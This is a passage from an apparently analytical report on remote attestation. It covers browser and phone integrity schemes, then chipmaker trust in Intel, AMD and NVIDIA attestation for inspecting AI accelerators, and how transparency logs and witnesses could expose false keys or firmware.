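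Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chromium project, urged Google to retract the proposal. He expected publishers to reject browsers that allowed extensions, including ad blockers. He thought a holdback would remove what little security the system offered without reliably preventing sites from excluding particular browsers. Whether a holdback would prevent this depends on its size and on how many customers a site is willing to lose. Google had settled neither question when it abandoned the proposal.

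On 2 November 2023, Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It planned instead to test a narrower feature for video and audio embedded in Android apps. The media provider would get a verdict on the device and the app, but no user or device identifiers.

### Apple's tokens and Google's Play Integrity

Apple had already introduced a related system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When a visit from Safari looks suspicious, the site can ask for a token. Once the device has passed Apple's check, an issuer such as Cloudflare or Fastly signs one, and the browser sends it to the site. The token shows only that a provider the site trusts has verified the device, according to HTTP Toolkit, a maker of web-debugging software. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), each device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, and websites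 can't use them to link a person's visits.

Apple's system protects users' privacy fairly well, but Apple still decides which software qualifies. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes Thomas Claburn, who considered Apple's system arguably less worrying than Google's plan because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome. A site that rejected every visitor without an Apple token would lose most of its audience.

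Mozilla wants to replace device attestation with evidence that a visitor has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or an established account. A site worried about bots needs to limit how often each visitor can act, and this evidence can be as good a basis for that limit as an approved phone. In Mozilla's draft design, called PACT, many organisations could vouch for their users, and each site would choose which ones to accept. The site would learn only that one of them had vouched for the visitor. A visitor with no such backing could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in. Because the site couldn't see which organisation vouched for whom, it would struggle to spot one that vouched carelessly, so Mozilla proposes computing a score for each organisation from encrypted data.

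Google's Play Integrity, which replaced SafetyNet, lets an Android app ask Google whether the phone and the app meet Google's standards. MacDonald (2026) found that about 90% of apps in every category referenced neither service, and adoption was low even among banking apps. In the 6,281 apps that called Play Integrity, most uses came from third-party packages, so some developers may be excluding phones without having deliberately chosen to.

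A small share of apps can still cause serious trouble if owners depend on them for income or access to public services. GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system based on Android, fails Play Integrity's stricter checks because Google hasn't certified it. In a thread titled *it might actually be over*, its developers wrote that many Uber and Lyft drivers suddenly had to stop using GrapheneOS when the companies banned it, although Uber seemed to have relented. They were also trying to persuade the people behind age-verification apps to accept phones that Google hasn't certified.

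Google's critics also dispute the security grounds for the exclusion. A GrapheneOS user complained to the European Commission, in *I sent this email to ec-dma@ec.europea.eu*, that Play Integrity approves phones running Android 5, which had received no security updates for eight years. The user is not a neutral source, but if the claim is right, Google's standard would fail Bechtold's test, because it accepts a less secure system while rejecting a more secure one. In March 2026, GrapheneOS wrote that it had raised Play Integrity with the Commission several times without result.

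Some European companies were promoting their own system, Unified Attestation. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS rejected it as a new gatekeeper that would replace Google's controls with a list managed by phone vendors. GrapheneOS mainly argued that companies that sell phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps. Moving the decision from Google to European companies might reassure European governments, but it would not help someone whose phone is on neither list.

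### What changes when the bank does its own checking

An Android phone can also produce signed evidence about itself, which a bank can check without asking Google. The evidence includes the key that verifies the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of its keys, so a bank can add them to its own list of acceptable systems. By September 2025, several prominent European banking apps had done this, according to GrapheneOS. Those apps could then accept GrapheneOS even if Google refused to certify it.

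This is the strongest practical case for local verification in the dispute over phones, but each bank has to agree separately, and the phones' signing keys still depend on Google's root certificates. GrapheneOS intends to add other roots once phones use them. It also recommends pinning, in which an app remembers a particular phone's key instead of trusting every key below the root. Without pinning, someone with a key leaked from a badly made phone could imitate a good one.

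Local verification doesn't help an owner who wants to misreport what their machine is running. A bank that checks the evidence itself still learns that the customer's phone runs GrapheneOS, and if it refuses service, the customer can't pretend to run something else. Local verification may even make it harder for owners to refuse attestation, because more organisations can demand it when they don't need the vendor's permission to check it.

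| Remedy | Can the owner conceal what the machine runs? | Who decides what is acceptable? | Can the owner refuse without much loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local verification | No | Each relying party, for machines whose keys the manufacturer certified | No |
| Owner override | Yes | The owner, in effect | No need to refuse |
| Holdback | Only by sending no token | The attester | Usually, if sites can't afford to reject everyone without a token |
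| Bechtold's security-only rule | No | Each service, within legal limits | No, but the owner of a secure system has less reason to |
| PACT | Yes, because the tokens don't describe software | Each site chooses whose users to accept | Mostly, because CAPTCHAs and logins remain |

### Chips that a state has agreed to have inspected

An inspectorate wants to trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner, and owner override would make that impossible. A host with override could make every accelerator in a data centre of 10,000 report approved firmware. With a 5% holdback, it could leave 500 of them unattested without breaking any rule. Critics describe attestation as treating the owner as an adversary, and that description fits the data centre well.

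The difference is that the host has agreed to attestation. Anderson recounts an example from Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe: people want cars to have odometers that the seller can't wind back. Drivers put up with this partly because buyers would otherwise pay less for a used car. Similarly, a state might accept truthful reports from its own chips because the other state would not otherwise limit its own computing, and each would gain if the other couldn't cheat. Unlike an Uber driver with GrapheneOS, the two states can also negotiate which firmware is acceptable, what inspectors may ask and what happens when a chip fails to attest.

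A state's consent is a weaker justification if the state must sign the agreement to buy any chips. Schoen's answer to the claim that attestation is voluntary would then apply to governments, as it already does to the cloud companies outside the United States that NVIDIA plans to require to install Fleet Intelligence. The chips may also belong to a private company that had no say in the agreement, although states routinely subject companies to inspections under treaties.

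Even if the host consents, the chipmaker still decides what is acceptable, and it has more of this power over accelerators than over phones. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) distinguishes "lockdown", in which a machine starts only software signed with keys it came with, from "certainty", in which the owner chooses the keys and the chip shows whether the software matches. GrapheneOS exists because some phones let their owners install a system signed with a different key. An H100 accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so two states with their own verifier could reject some of NVIDIA's releases but could not write and approve a replacement.

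Anderson raised the same worry about national dependence at a symposium in Berlin. He imagined a US president in 2010 with two red buttons, one that launched missiles at China and another that turned off all of China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He called this only a slight exaggeration. For data-centre chips, the closest equivalent is a forced revocation of certificates. Two states can agree beforehand to investigate a forced revocation together, whereas a phone user whose bank relies on Google's verdict has to accept it.

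An agreement also has to prevent inspection from becoming a general obligation to attest. Chips that can produce reports for an inspectorate can produce them for anyone else who sends a nonce, including export officials and commercial customers. The host controls the network, so it can block those requests. But if chip suppliers or lenders began to require the same reports, a host that refused could lose access to chips or loans. The agreement could forbid either side to demand the evidence for other purposes, but it would not bind a chipmaker that had not signed it.

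## Does offline checking remove the need to trust the chipmaker?

No. Offline checking stops the chipmaker from deciding the result of each attestation, but a dishonest chipmaker could still vouch for chips that don't exist. An honest one might do the same if its government ordered it to and forbade it to tell anyone. The table compares what a dishonest or coerced chipmaker could do if it ran an online service with what it could do if it only supplied files for local checking.

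| What the chipmaker could do | With an online service | With local checking | Could anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a false result | Yes | No, the verifier works out the result itself | Only someone who can check the same evidence elsewhere |
| Refuse service | Yes, at any check | Only when a site needs new files | Yes, but the reason may be unclear |
| Revoke selectively | Yes | Yes, once the new revocation data arrives | The chip's owner would, but may be unable to prove that the revocation was unjustified |
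| Certify a key held outside any chip | Yes | Yes | Not from the evidence |
| Keep a copy of a chip's key | Yes | Yes | Not from the evidence |
| Publish reference values for backdoored firmware | Yes | Yes | Only someone who finds the backdoor |
| Show different collateral to different parties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the parties compare files |

### Refusals and revocations

An online service that checks 10,000 chips every day can refuse 3.65 million times a year. With local checking, the chipmaker can refuse only when a site needs something new from it. Intel says the security updates that require new platform keys generally come no more than twice a year. After each one, Intel must approve a multi-processor server's new registration data before issuing certificates for the updated firmware. If Intel refuses, the server can still run enclaves, but it can't attest to anyone outside.

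A chipmaker gains little leverage over a customer by withholding files that apply to many chips, because another customer can download files such as Intel's revocation lists or TCB Info and pass them on. It has more leverage through certificates for individual processors, and refusing to issue one can have much the same effect as revoking one. Intel publishes its revocations in signed lists, and its *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines their format. Outsiders can therefore see that Intel has withdrawn a certificate, but no public record shows that it has refused to issue one.

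Intel's documentation for the registration interface lists a single error code for both invalid and revoked processors. It describes no signature on that response, so a host state that accused Intel of refusing a processor for political reasons could not prove what Intel had told it.

AMD could refuse in a similar way. Its revocation lists apparently can't single out one chip, but its certificate server returns an error for chip identifiers that don't exist, and it could return the same error for a real chip. The host would find out when it next needed a certificate. The host could keep using its old firmware and existing certificate, but only until the inspectorate stopped accepting that firmware version.

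### Certificates for keys outside any chip

A certificate can pass a local check even if its private key isn't in a chip, because the certificate doesn't show where the key is stored. A chipmaker could generate 1,000 key pairs on an ordinary computer, certify them, and use the computer to sign reports with measurements that match the reference values.

Someone could issue false certificates without the chipmaker's management knowing. According to NVIDIA, the certificate hierarchy for its switch trays, the units that connect the GPUs in a rack, has a root, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and further authorities for the manufacturing facilities, which certify devices directly. Someone who controlled a facility's authority could do this without involving headquarters. A verifier that learned of it could reject everything that authority had certified, but would also reject the genuine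 devices.

Attestation of Intel's multi-processor servers depends on a check that Intel makes when the server is registered. The processors generate the server's platform keys when it first starts, and each processor signs the registration data with its own key. Intel's registration server compares these signatures with its database of genuine processors. Verifiers see only the resulting certificate, not the signatures, and the certificate would look the same if Intel skipped the comparison. Intel acknowledges that verifiers "rely on the assertion" of its registration server that the platform is trustworthy.

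An outsider could look for false certificates by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips produced. But that would require reliable production figures and a complete record of the certificates, such as a public log.

### Which secrets does Intel keep?

A chipmaker that has a copy of a real chip's key can sign as that chip under its genuine certificate, without issuing a false one.

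Intel's SGX processors contain two root keys in fuses, tiny components that the factory can set only once. The Root Seal Key helps protect data that enclaves store outside the processor. Intel says in a support article last reviewed in July 2024 that it generates this key at random, burns it into the fuses and removes all traces of it from its systems. The Root Provisioning Key is for attestation, and Sharemind writes that Intel keeps a copy for that purpose. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel no longer publishes documentation on this key.

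The retained copy appears to be enough to compute the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), on which every quote from a processor depends. In simplified form, the processor derives the PCK like this:

private key = F(Root Provisioning Key, enclave's signer, security versions)

public key = private key × G

F is a one-way function, and G is a published point on an elliptic curve. Because the enclave's signer is one of the inputs, an enclave that Intel has not signed gets a different key. Intel knows all the inputs, so it can repeat the calculation. Its certificate service appears to do so, because a request for a single-processor server's certificate contains an encrypted identifier and version numbers but no public key, yet the certificate Intel returns contains the public key.

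Intel says only that it derives the "public parts" of these keys. But this method computes the public half from the private half, so Intel's system would have to compute the private half at least briefly. This is an inference from Intel's documents and Sharemind's account.

With the private half, Intel could create an attestation key on any computer and sign a report stating that its quoting enclave had made the key. It could then sign a quote containing any measurements it chose, and the quote would pass every step of the local check. Security updates wouldn't prevent this, because the Root Provisioning Key stays the same and Intel also knows the new version numbers.

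Owners of multi-processor servers have some choice over whether Intel stores the shared platform keys, from which the certification key is derived. The server sends these keys to Intel in encrypted form. If the owner registers the server directly with Intel's registration service, Intel stores them. If the owner registers indirectly, by requesting a certificate with the platform manifest, Intel says it discards them as soon as it has derived the certification key. The certificate's CachedKeys flag is true for direct registration and false for indirect registration. Neither the owner nor Intel's service can change the choice later for the same platform keys.

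A verifier could therefore accept only certificates with CachedKeys set to false, but it would be relying on Intel's own statement that it had not kept the keys. The server also generates a new platform key after each security update and sends it to Intel. With two updates a year, Intel would receive keys from one server 11 times in five years, and the verifier would have to trust that Intel had discarded them every time.

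Intel says a retained platform key alone cannot unlock data that enclaves have already stored, because that also requires a value unique to the server. Someone with the key could still impersonate the server and trick a customer into sending new data. Impersonation is the greater threat to an inspectorate, because the inspectorate is trying to find out whether the chips exist and what they are running.

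Intel's older attestation scheme, EPID, was better in this respect, at least in theory. Intel wrote that it "never knows" a processor's EPID private key, which the joining protocol hides from it. Swami's doubts about the encrypted backups make this claim less certain. Even so, when Intel moved to DCAP, it stopped deciding the result of each attestation but began relying on keys that it can probably compute.

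Outsiders can also extract genuine attestation keys, as researchers did in 2025, so a false attestation can have a valid certificate chain even when the chipmaker is honest.

### Do AMD and NVIDIA keep chip secrets?

AMD's documents, like Intel's, suggest that the company keeps a copy of each chip's secret. One sign is the way AMD issues certificates on request. Another is that it issues certificates for unreleased firmware. A chip can't derive keys for firmware newer than its own, so AMD is unlikely to have read those public keys from the chip at the factory. Some cryptographic schemes can produce a series of public keys without revealing the private ones, but AMD's specification doesn't describe one.

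AMD's certificate server uses hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys. The modules make the keys harder to steal, but they would not stop AMD from signing with those keys, whether by choice or under a government order. The specification doesn't say whether the modules hold chip secrets.

AMD does keep the seeds from which it derives the VLEK, the cloud providers' key, so it can presumably sign as any provider that uses a VLEK.

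NVIDIA makes a stronger claim than either in its *Switch System Attestation View*, which says the private keys that sign measurements are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". The document covers the components of a switch tray in a GB200 system, such as its management controller and switch chips, but not the GPUs.

*Nvidia Hopper H100*, documentation from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, says that the factory burns a unique key into each H100 but doesn't say where the key comes from. The GPU may generate the key internally, or a factory computer may generate it and write it to the fuses. In the second case, NVIDIA could keep or delete its copy.

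NVIDIA has less need than Intel or AMD to keep its chips' secrets, at least for some products. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the factory gives each BlueField-3, a processor for network cards, one certificate and stores it in write-protected memory. Each time the device starts, its own hardware and firmware generate further certificates containing hashes of the current firmware. NVIDIA can therefore release new firmware without computing a new key for every device. Intel and AMD need a way to know every new public key because they issue a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. If NVIDIA's GPUs follow the BlueField-3 design, NVIDIA could delete the GPUs' secrets and still support them.

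### What outsiders can test

Showing that a chipmaker can compute a key is easier than showing that it can't. For example, an inspectorate could buy an AMD server processor, keep it disconnected, and use another computer to request the certificate from AMD for a firmware version that the chip has never run. It could then install that version, have the chip sign a report, and check the signature with the certificate. A valid signature would show that AMD had produced the correct public key without any new information from the chip.

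No similar test can prove that a chipmaker deleted something. In a support article on the Root Seal Key, Intel responds to a reader who was "unable to validate" how the key stays private from Intel, but it offers only its own assurance. An auditor in the factory could watch the procedure, but a copy of the secrets would be easy to hide. If each secret were 32 bytes, the secrets of a million chips would fit in a 32-megabyte file.

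The CachedKeys flag is hardly easier to check. An owner could test it by requesting a new certificate with only the server's identifier, which Intel can't issue if it has discarded the server's keys. But Intel could also refuse the request while still holding the keys.

Examining the chip's design would show more, particularly whether a GPU can generate its own key. But such an examination is hard for NVIDIA's products because, as Gu and colleagues describe, public specifications are lacking.

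An inspectorate that examined a device and certified its key would not have to rely on NVIDIA's word that the key belonged to a real device. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware specifications, describes devices whose identity keys other organisations can certify under their own roots, and BlueField-3 has room for customers' certificate chains. But if NVIDIA had a copy of the private key, it could still make signatures that passed a check against the inspectorate's certificate. Protection against copies requires other parties to take part when the chip gets its key.

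Until then, a verifier that distrusts Intel or AMD should assume that the company can sign attestations on behalf of any of its processors. NVIDIA's documents don't settle whether it can do the same for its GPUs, and a cautious verifier would assume that it can.

### Backdoored firmware and mismatched files

Firmware can match its reference values and still contain a backdoor, so someone has to examine the firmware itself. A state could do this for one version of a GPU's firmware and then accept only that version, but it would have to repeat the work after each update.

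Intel's signing key for enclaves creates a further risk. Intel says only enclaves it has signed can access the PCK, so it could sign one that reads and reveals the key, even if it had retained no chip secrets from manufacturing. Someone would have to run that enclave on the server, and the owner can refuse. But a host colluding with Intel would run it, and the verifier couldn't tell, because the quote doesn't show which other enclaves have read the PCK.

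Verifiers also have to rely on the chipmaker to explain attestation failures that have innocent causes. NVIDIA warned that genuine Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a memory repair. The repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. NVIDIA said these failures were not a security vulnerability. That is probably right, but a verifier can't confirm it from the mismatch alone. A chipmaker that wanted to protect a cheating host could give the same kind of explanation for altered hardware.

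Conflicting collateral is the easiest of these problems to detect. If Intel gave two states revocation lists with the same number and date, but only one list included a certain chip, the two signed lists would prove the inconsistency. Files with different dates or version numbers may differ for innocent reasons, so verifiers have to compare the dates and version numbers as well.

Inspectorates should compare root certificates in the same way. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists hashes of the root and intermediate certificates for its platforms. Each hash has 64 characters, so two inspectorates could read the hashes of their own copies to each other over the telephone. This would reveal that one of them had received a different root, but not that a false certificate had been issued under the correct root.

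### What local checking gains

The most immediate gain from offline checking is that the chipmaker cannot block individual attestations. If its government orders it to stop serving a country, an online service can stop at the next check. Stored Intel files would keep working until they expired, which would give two states some weeks to negotiate, and they could agree to accept older files during the talks.

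Two offline verifiers that apply the same rules to the same evidence and files, with the same date, should reach the same result. If they don't, one of them has made an error, and they can compare their steps to find it. A customer who disputes an online result may have only the service's answer to examine.

The inspectorate, the host and a neutral third state could each check the same evidence with software they wrote themselves, so one programmer's mistake or one bribed official would no longer decide the result. All three would still accept a false certificate issued under the chipmaker's root, because they all trust that root.

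Finally, an inspectorate can keep the evidence and recheck it later. Suppose it learns in 2031 that a factory certified 500 false keys in 2028. It can search its archive for those certificates and correct its earlier counts. If it had saved only passes and fails, it would know that some of its results were wrong but not which ones. The archive may also deter a chipmaker from cheating, because every false certificate it signs stays in a foreign government's files, and a later leak or defector could reveal that it is false.

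### The case for a hosted verifier

One advantage of a well-run online service is fast revocation, which local checking can't easily match. When a chipmaker learns that a key has leaked, it can make its service reject the key almost immediately for every customer. Local verifiers would each keep accepting the key until they fetched the updated revocation list, which could take weeks at an isolated site.

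A specialist team may also make fewer errors than a customer, who could, for example, forget to check the quoting enclave's identity when verifying an Intel quote and accept an impostor. A customer who uses both processors and GPUs can rely on Intel's hosted verifier and has no checking procedure to maintain for either. A service also receives results from many customers, so it could probably recognise that a memory repair was causing failures sooner than a single company investigating two rejected GPUs.

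Despite these advantages, a mistake in a hosted verifier affects every customer at the same time, as does a wrongful revocation. With local checking, customers who haven't updated their files would at least get a different result, which might lead someone to investigate.

An independent company can run the hosted verifier instead of the chipmaker. It can download Intel's revocation lists every hour, employ specialists and keep its customers' evidence for later rechecking. It could reject revoked keys nearly as fast as Intel's own service, though it would learn of a leaked key only when Intel published the revocation. Customers would have to trust this company as well, but they could check its results by rechecking some of the evidence with their own software.

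Fast revocation probably matters most to a company about to send a secret AI model to a rented server, because the company can't recover the model once a fake server has it. An inspectorate has more to gain from local checking, because it can recheck its evidence when newer revocation data arrives.

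## Can public logs expose false keys and firmware values?

A public log makes it much harder for a chipmaker to certify a false key in secret, as long as verifiers reject unlogged certificates and someone checks the entries against real chips. The log can't reveal that someone holds a copy of a genuine chip's key. For firmware, a log can show that everyone received the same reference values, but not that the firmware is safe.

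### Certificate Transparency

Website owners faced a similar problem because browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them could certify a false key for a website without its owner finding out. Certificate Transparency addresses this with public logs of website certificates. The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without risking detection. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) that the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the people it affects find out.

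Anyone can submit a certificate to a log. The operator returns a signed timestamp, which the website can show to browsers along with its certificate. The designers want browsers to refuse certificates without a timestamp, because this would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. If an operator signs a timestamp but never adds the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

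Website owners, or companies working for them, act as monitors. They regularly download the new entries and look for certificates that the owner never requested. The owner can then ask the authority to revoke them.

### Hashes and proofs

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, like the register of declared chips described earlier. Laurie and colleagues define two kinds of hash, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

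leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. In a log with n entries, the left branch covers the first k, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right branch covers the rest. Each branch divides in the same way until single entries remain. The hash at the top is the root, and changing any entry changes it. The operator periodically signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing the signed tree head.

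An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose a log has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and a verifier wants proof that it contains entry 3. The operator supplies three hashes: the leaf hash of entry 2, the hash that covers entries 0 and 1, and the hash that covers entries 4 to 6. The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

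For a log with one entry for each of 4,194,304 (2²²) chips, the proof contains one 32-byte hash for each of the tree's 22 levels, or 704 bytes. The proofs for all 10,000 accelerators in the inspected data centre would total about 7 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the seven-entry log had three entries when the verifier last checked it. The operator supplies the leaf hashes of entries 2 and 3, the hash covering entries 0 and 1, and the hash covering entries 4 to 6. The verifier computes the old root from the hashes covering entries 0 to 2, and the new root from all four hashes. If both roots match those in the signed tree heads, the first three entries haven't changed. For a log of five million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

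Both proofs work across an air gap. Someone brings in a recent signed tree head on the monthly disc, and the host supplies an inclusion proof with each chip's certificate. Chips that the chipmaker logged after that tree head can't pass until the next disc arrives.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people, which is called a split view. For example, a chipmaker that runs its own log and wants an inspectorate to accept 2,000 false accelerators could show the inspectorate a tree that includes the accelerators' certificates and show everyone else a tree that doesn't. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be correct, because each tree is consistent with its own history.

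Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise treating each log as a trusted third party. Apple prohibits the website-certificate logs its devices accept from presenting conflicting views, but the rule helps only if someone can detect a violation. Monitors can look for violations by comparing the tree heads they have received, which takes little effort because one root hash covers millions of entries.

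Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent organisation that signs tree heads along with the log's operator:

1. The witness stores the last tree head that it signed.
2. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two.
3. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the new tree head and stores it.
4. Verifiers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

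If there are n witnesses and a verifier requires k signatures, an operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. Requiring four signatures raises that to three, but then any two witnesses can block new tree heads by refusing to sign. Two states could instead appoint one witness each and require both signatures. The operator would then need both witnesses to be dishonest, but either state could stop the log from advancing. The states would therefore need to agree in advance how long an old tree head stays acceptable.

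Some logs rely on protected hardware instead of witnesses. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that an operator could run two such logs, both of which pass attestation, and write to one while showing users the other. In their system, the log generates a permanent key pair inside the protected hardware, and users check that the service they rely on writes to the log with that key. The design assumes that hardware vendors are honest, so it would not help an inspectorate find false Intel certificates if Intel had also certified the log's hardware. Running the log on another maker's processor would avoid this problem.

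### One entry per chip

A log of endorsement keys is simplest when each chip has one permanent certificate, as with a TPM's endorsement key or an H100's identity key. Intel and AMD issue new certificates as the firmware changes, up to 11 per chip in five years under the earlier assumptions. Four million chips could then produce 46 million entries, and an inclusion proof would grow to 26 hashes. Monitors would have to count distinct chips instead of entries.

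The verifier has to reject any chip certificate that lacks an inclusion proof. Otherwise, a dishonest chipmaker could leave its false certificates out of the log. The table assumes that verifiers enforce this rule and that each chip has one entry.

| What the chipmaker could do | What would give it away | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key without logging it | The missing inclusion proof | Every verifier |
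| Log certificates for chips that don't exist | More entries than chips | Monitors with accurate production figures |
| Certify a second key for a real chip | Two entries with one chip identifier | The chip's owner |
| Show the inspectorate a separate log | Conflicting tree heads | Witnesses |
| Sign with a copy of a logged chip's key | Nothing in the log | Nobody, from the log alone |

Log entries for invented chips are harder to detect than false website certificates. A website's owner can recognise a certificate that they didn't request, but an invented chip has no owner to notice the false entry. Monitors would have to compare the number of entries with production and shipment figures. If 2,000 of a log's 4,194,304 entries were false, the excess would be about 0.05%. Outsiders who could estimate production only to within 1% might miss about 42,000 false entries, more than four times the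 number of chips in the data centre. The chipmaker could also reuse the identifiers of chips that failed testing, so that the number of entries matched the number of chips that left the production line.

Buyers' records and production dates allow more precise comparisons. The chipmaker could tell each buyer which log entries belong to that buyer's chips, and the buyers could confirm them. Entries that no buyer claimed would need an explanation, although a buyer working with the chipmaker could claim false ones. If a factory stopped making a model in 2026, new entries for that model in 2028 would be suspicious. Checking dates would push a dishonest chipmaker to plant its false certificates years in advance, during normal production.

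Within one data centre, inspectors don't need production figures. They could pick 20 certificates at random and ask the host to show them each matching chip signing a nonce while disconnected from the network. If 2,000 of the 10,000 certificates were false, the chance of picking at least one false certificate would be about 99%. The log records when the chipmaker issued each certificate, so the chipmaker couldn't backdate replacements after the inspectors had left.

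Comparing the log with real chips can't reveal a copied key, because the log correctly contains one entry for the one real chip that has that key. Intel and AMD can probably compute their processors' keys, so a log of keys would constrain them much less than it would constrain a chipmaker that kept no copies.

### Hiding production figures

An ordinary log of chip certificates would show how many chips of each model the company certified and when, so competitors could calculate its weekly output. If the certificates contained serial numbers, a cloud customer who had seen one chip's certificate could find out roughly when the factory made that chip and others with nearby serial numbers.

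The chipmaker can easily hide the contents of the entries. For each chip, it can hash the certificate together with a random number, log the hash, and give the random number to the buyer. The buyer passes the number to the verifier, who recomputes the hash and checks the inclusion proof. Everyone else sees only a 32-byte hash that doesn't reveal the certificate. However, a chip's owner can then no longer search the log for a second certificate with the same identifier. Privacy is also a concern for website certificates, and *Proof of Cloud* cites papers from 2017 and 2023 on adding it to Certificate Transparency.

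The number of entries is harder to hide without defeating the purpose of the log. A chipmaker could add exactly 100,000 entries every week, using blanks to make up the number. Outsiders would learn only that it made no more than 5.2 million chips a year, but false certificates could be hidden among the blanks. Auditors from both states could inspect the blanks in confidence and compare the remaining entries with factory records. Publishing one batch of blinded entries each quarter is probably a better compromise, because outsiders could still count the total but would see four figures a year instead of a daily record.

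Asking the operator for an inclusion proof also identifies the chip, as an OCSP query does. The chipmaker can avoid this by delivering the proof with the chip, or a verifier can download every leaf hash and compute the proofs itself. For 4,194,304 chips, the file would be about 134 megabytes, which fits on a disc.

### What a log of firmware can show

A dishonest chipmaker could give one data centre backdoored firmware and sign matching reference values. The chips would pass a local check, and nobody elsewhere would see the firmware or the values. If verifiers accepted only reference values from a public log, the chipmaker would have to publish those values, and monitors might notice two sets for the same version number.

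*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes how an attacker can get around a public log by delaying updates for selected internet addresses, so that those users stay on an older, vulnerable version after everyone else has updated. The old version is also in the log, so verifiers need a rule about which versions are recent enough.

If the chipmaker puts the backdoor in the firmware it sends to everyone, the log will contain the same bad values for everyone. Finding the backdoor requires reading the source code and confirming that the chipmaker built the firmware from it. Reproducible builds make the second step possible, because the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. The 2024 framework sets out a procedure for outside reviewers:

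1. The chipmaker gives each reviewer the source code and a provenance statement, which lists the compiler, commands and settings it used.
2. The reviewer reads the code, compiles it on their own computer and hashes the result.
3. The reviewer compares the hash with the one in the log. If they match, the firmware came from the code that the reviewer read.
4. The reviewer signs a report and adds it to the log.

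Even one different byte produces a different hash, so a build that inserts the current date will fail the comparison. The reviewers also need to trust the compiler, because it could insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. Reviewers also miss vulnerabilities, and the framework cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell as serious examples in widely used open-source software. According to the framework, there is no known scalable way to confirm that a physical chip matches its published design, so the procedure would not detect a backdoor in the silicon.

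A full review is expensive, but an article in ACM Queue argues that a few organisations can carry out the audits and everyone who uses the same log can benefit. The chipmaker could show its source code to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it. The two states could each send a team and log their reports separately. When a security update can't wait for a review, the framework suggests that the chipmaker release it with a signed promise of a review by a fixed date.

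Companies differ widely in how much outsiders can review. According to the framework, Intel had published the source code of its TDX modules with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD had published its SEV firmware without even basic documentation. Reviewers of NVIDIA's GPUs would face the undocumented components and opaque data described earlier.

### Systems that use logs

Apple runs its own servers for AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it publishes measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple can't secretly run unlogged code on the server that handles one person's requests, because that person's device would refuse to send them. Apple can still log a bad version, but outsiders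 then have a chance to find the problem.

Apple promised to release each software image within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A backdoored version could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. The images include the start-up software in readable form, but Apple publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts. Researchers can run a version of the software on a Mac, using tools announced in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, wrote in April that Apple publishes every production build to the log.

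Apple protects the servers' keys differently. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and checks the server again when it arrives at the data centre. Apple certifies the server's keys only after several of its teams have cross-checked the data while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple describes the log as a record of code, so users rely on the observer rather than the log to catch certificates for servers that don't exist.

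Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a log called Rekor that other organisations can use. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that uses protected hardware to process data from many people's devices. The system's developers publish signed endorsements of the server software and its data-access policies to Rekor. Devices can require an inclusion proof, which shows that an endorsement is in the log, before they accept the software. Outsiders who watch Rekor can find every version that a device requiring this proof could accept. An independent non-profit runs Rekor, so the company that runs the servers would need the non-profit's help to alter the log.

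The IETF is writing a general standard for such logs, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) gives only software examples, but the architecture also allows statements about hardware. The log operator gives the issuer a signed receipt, which anyone can check without contacting the log. Issuers can encrypt their statements, which would suit a chipmaker that wants to hide its production data. The architecture doesn't prevent dishonest statements and relies on auditors to find them. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which was still a draft in May 2026, specifies how software should communicate with these logs.

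### Do Intel, AMD and NVIDIA log anything today?

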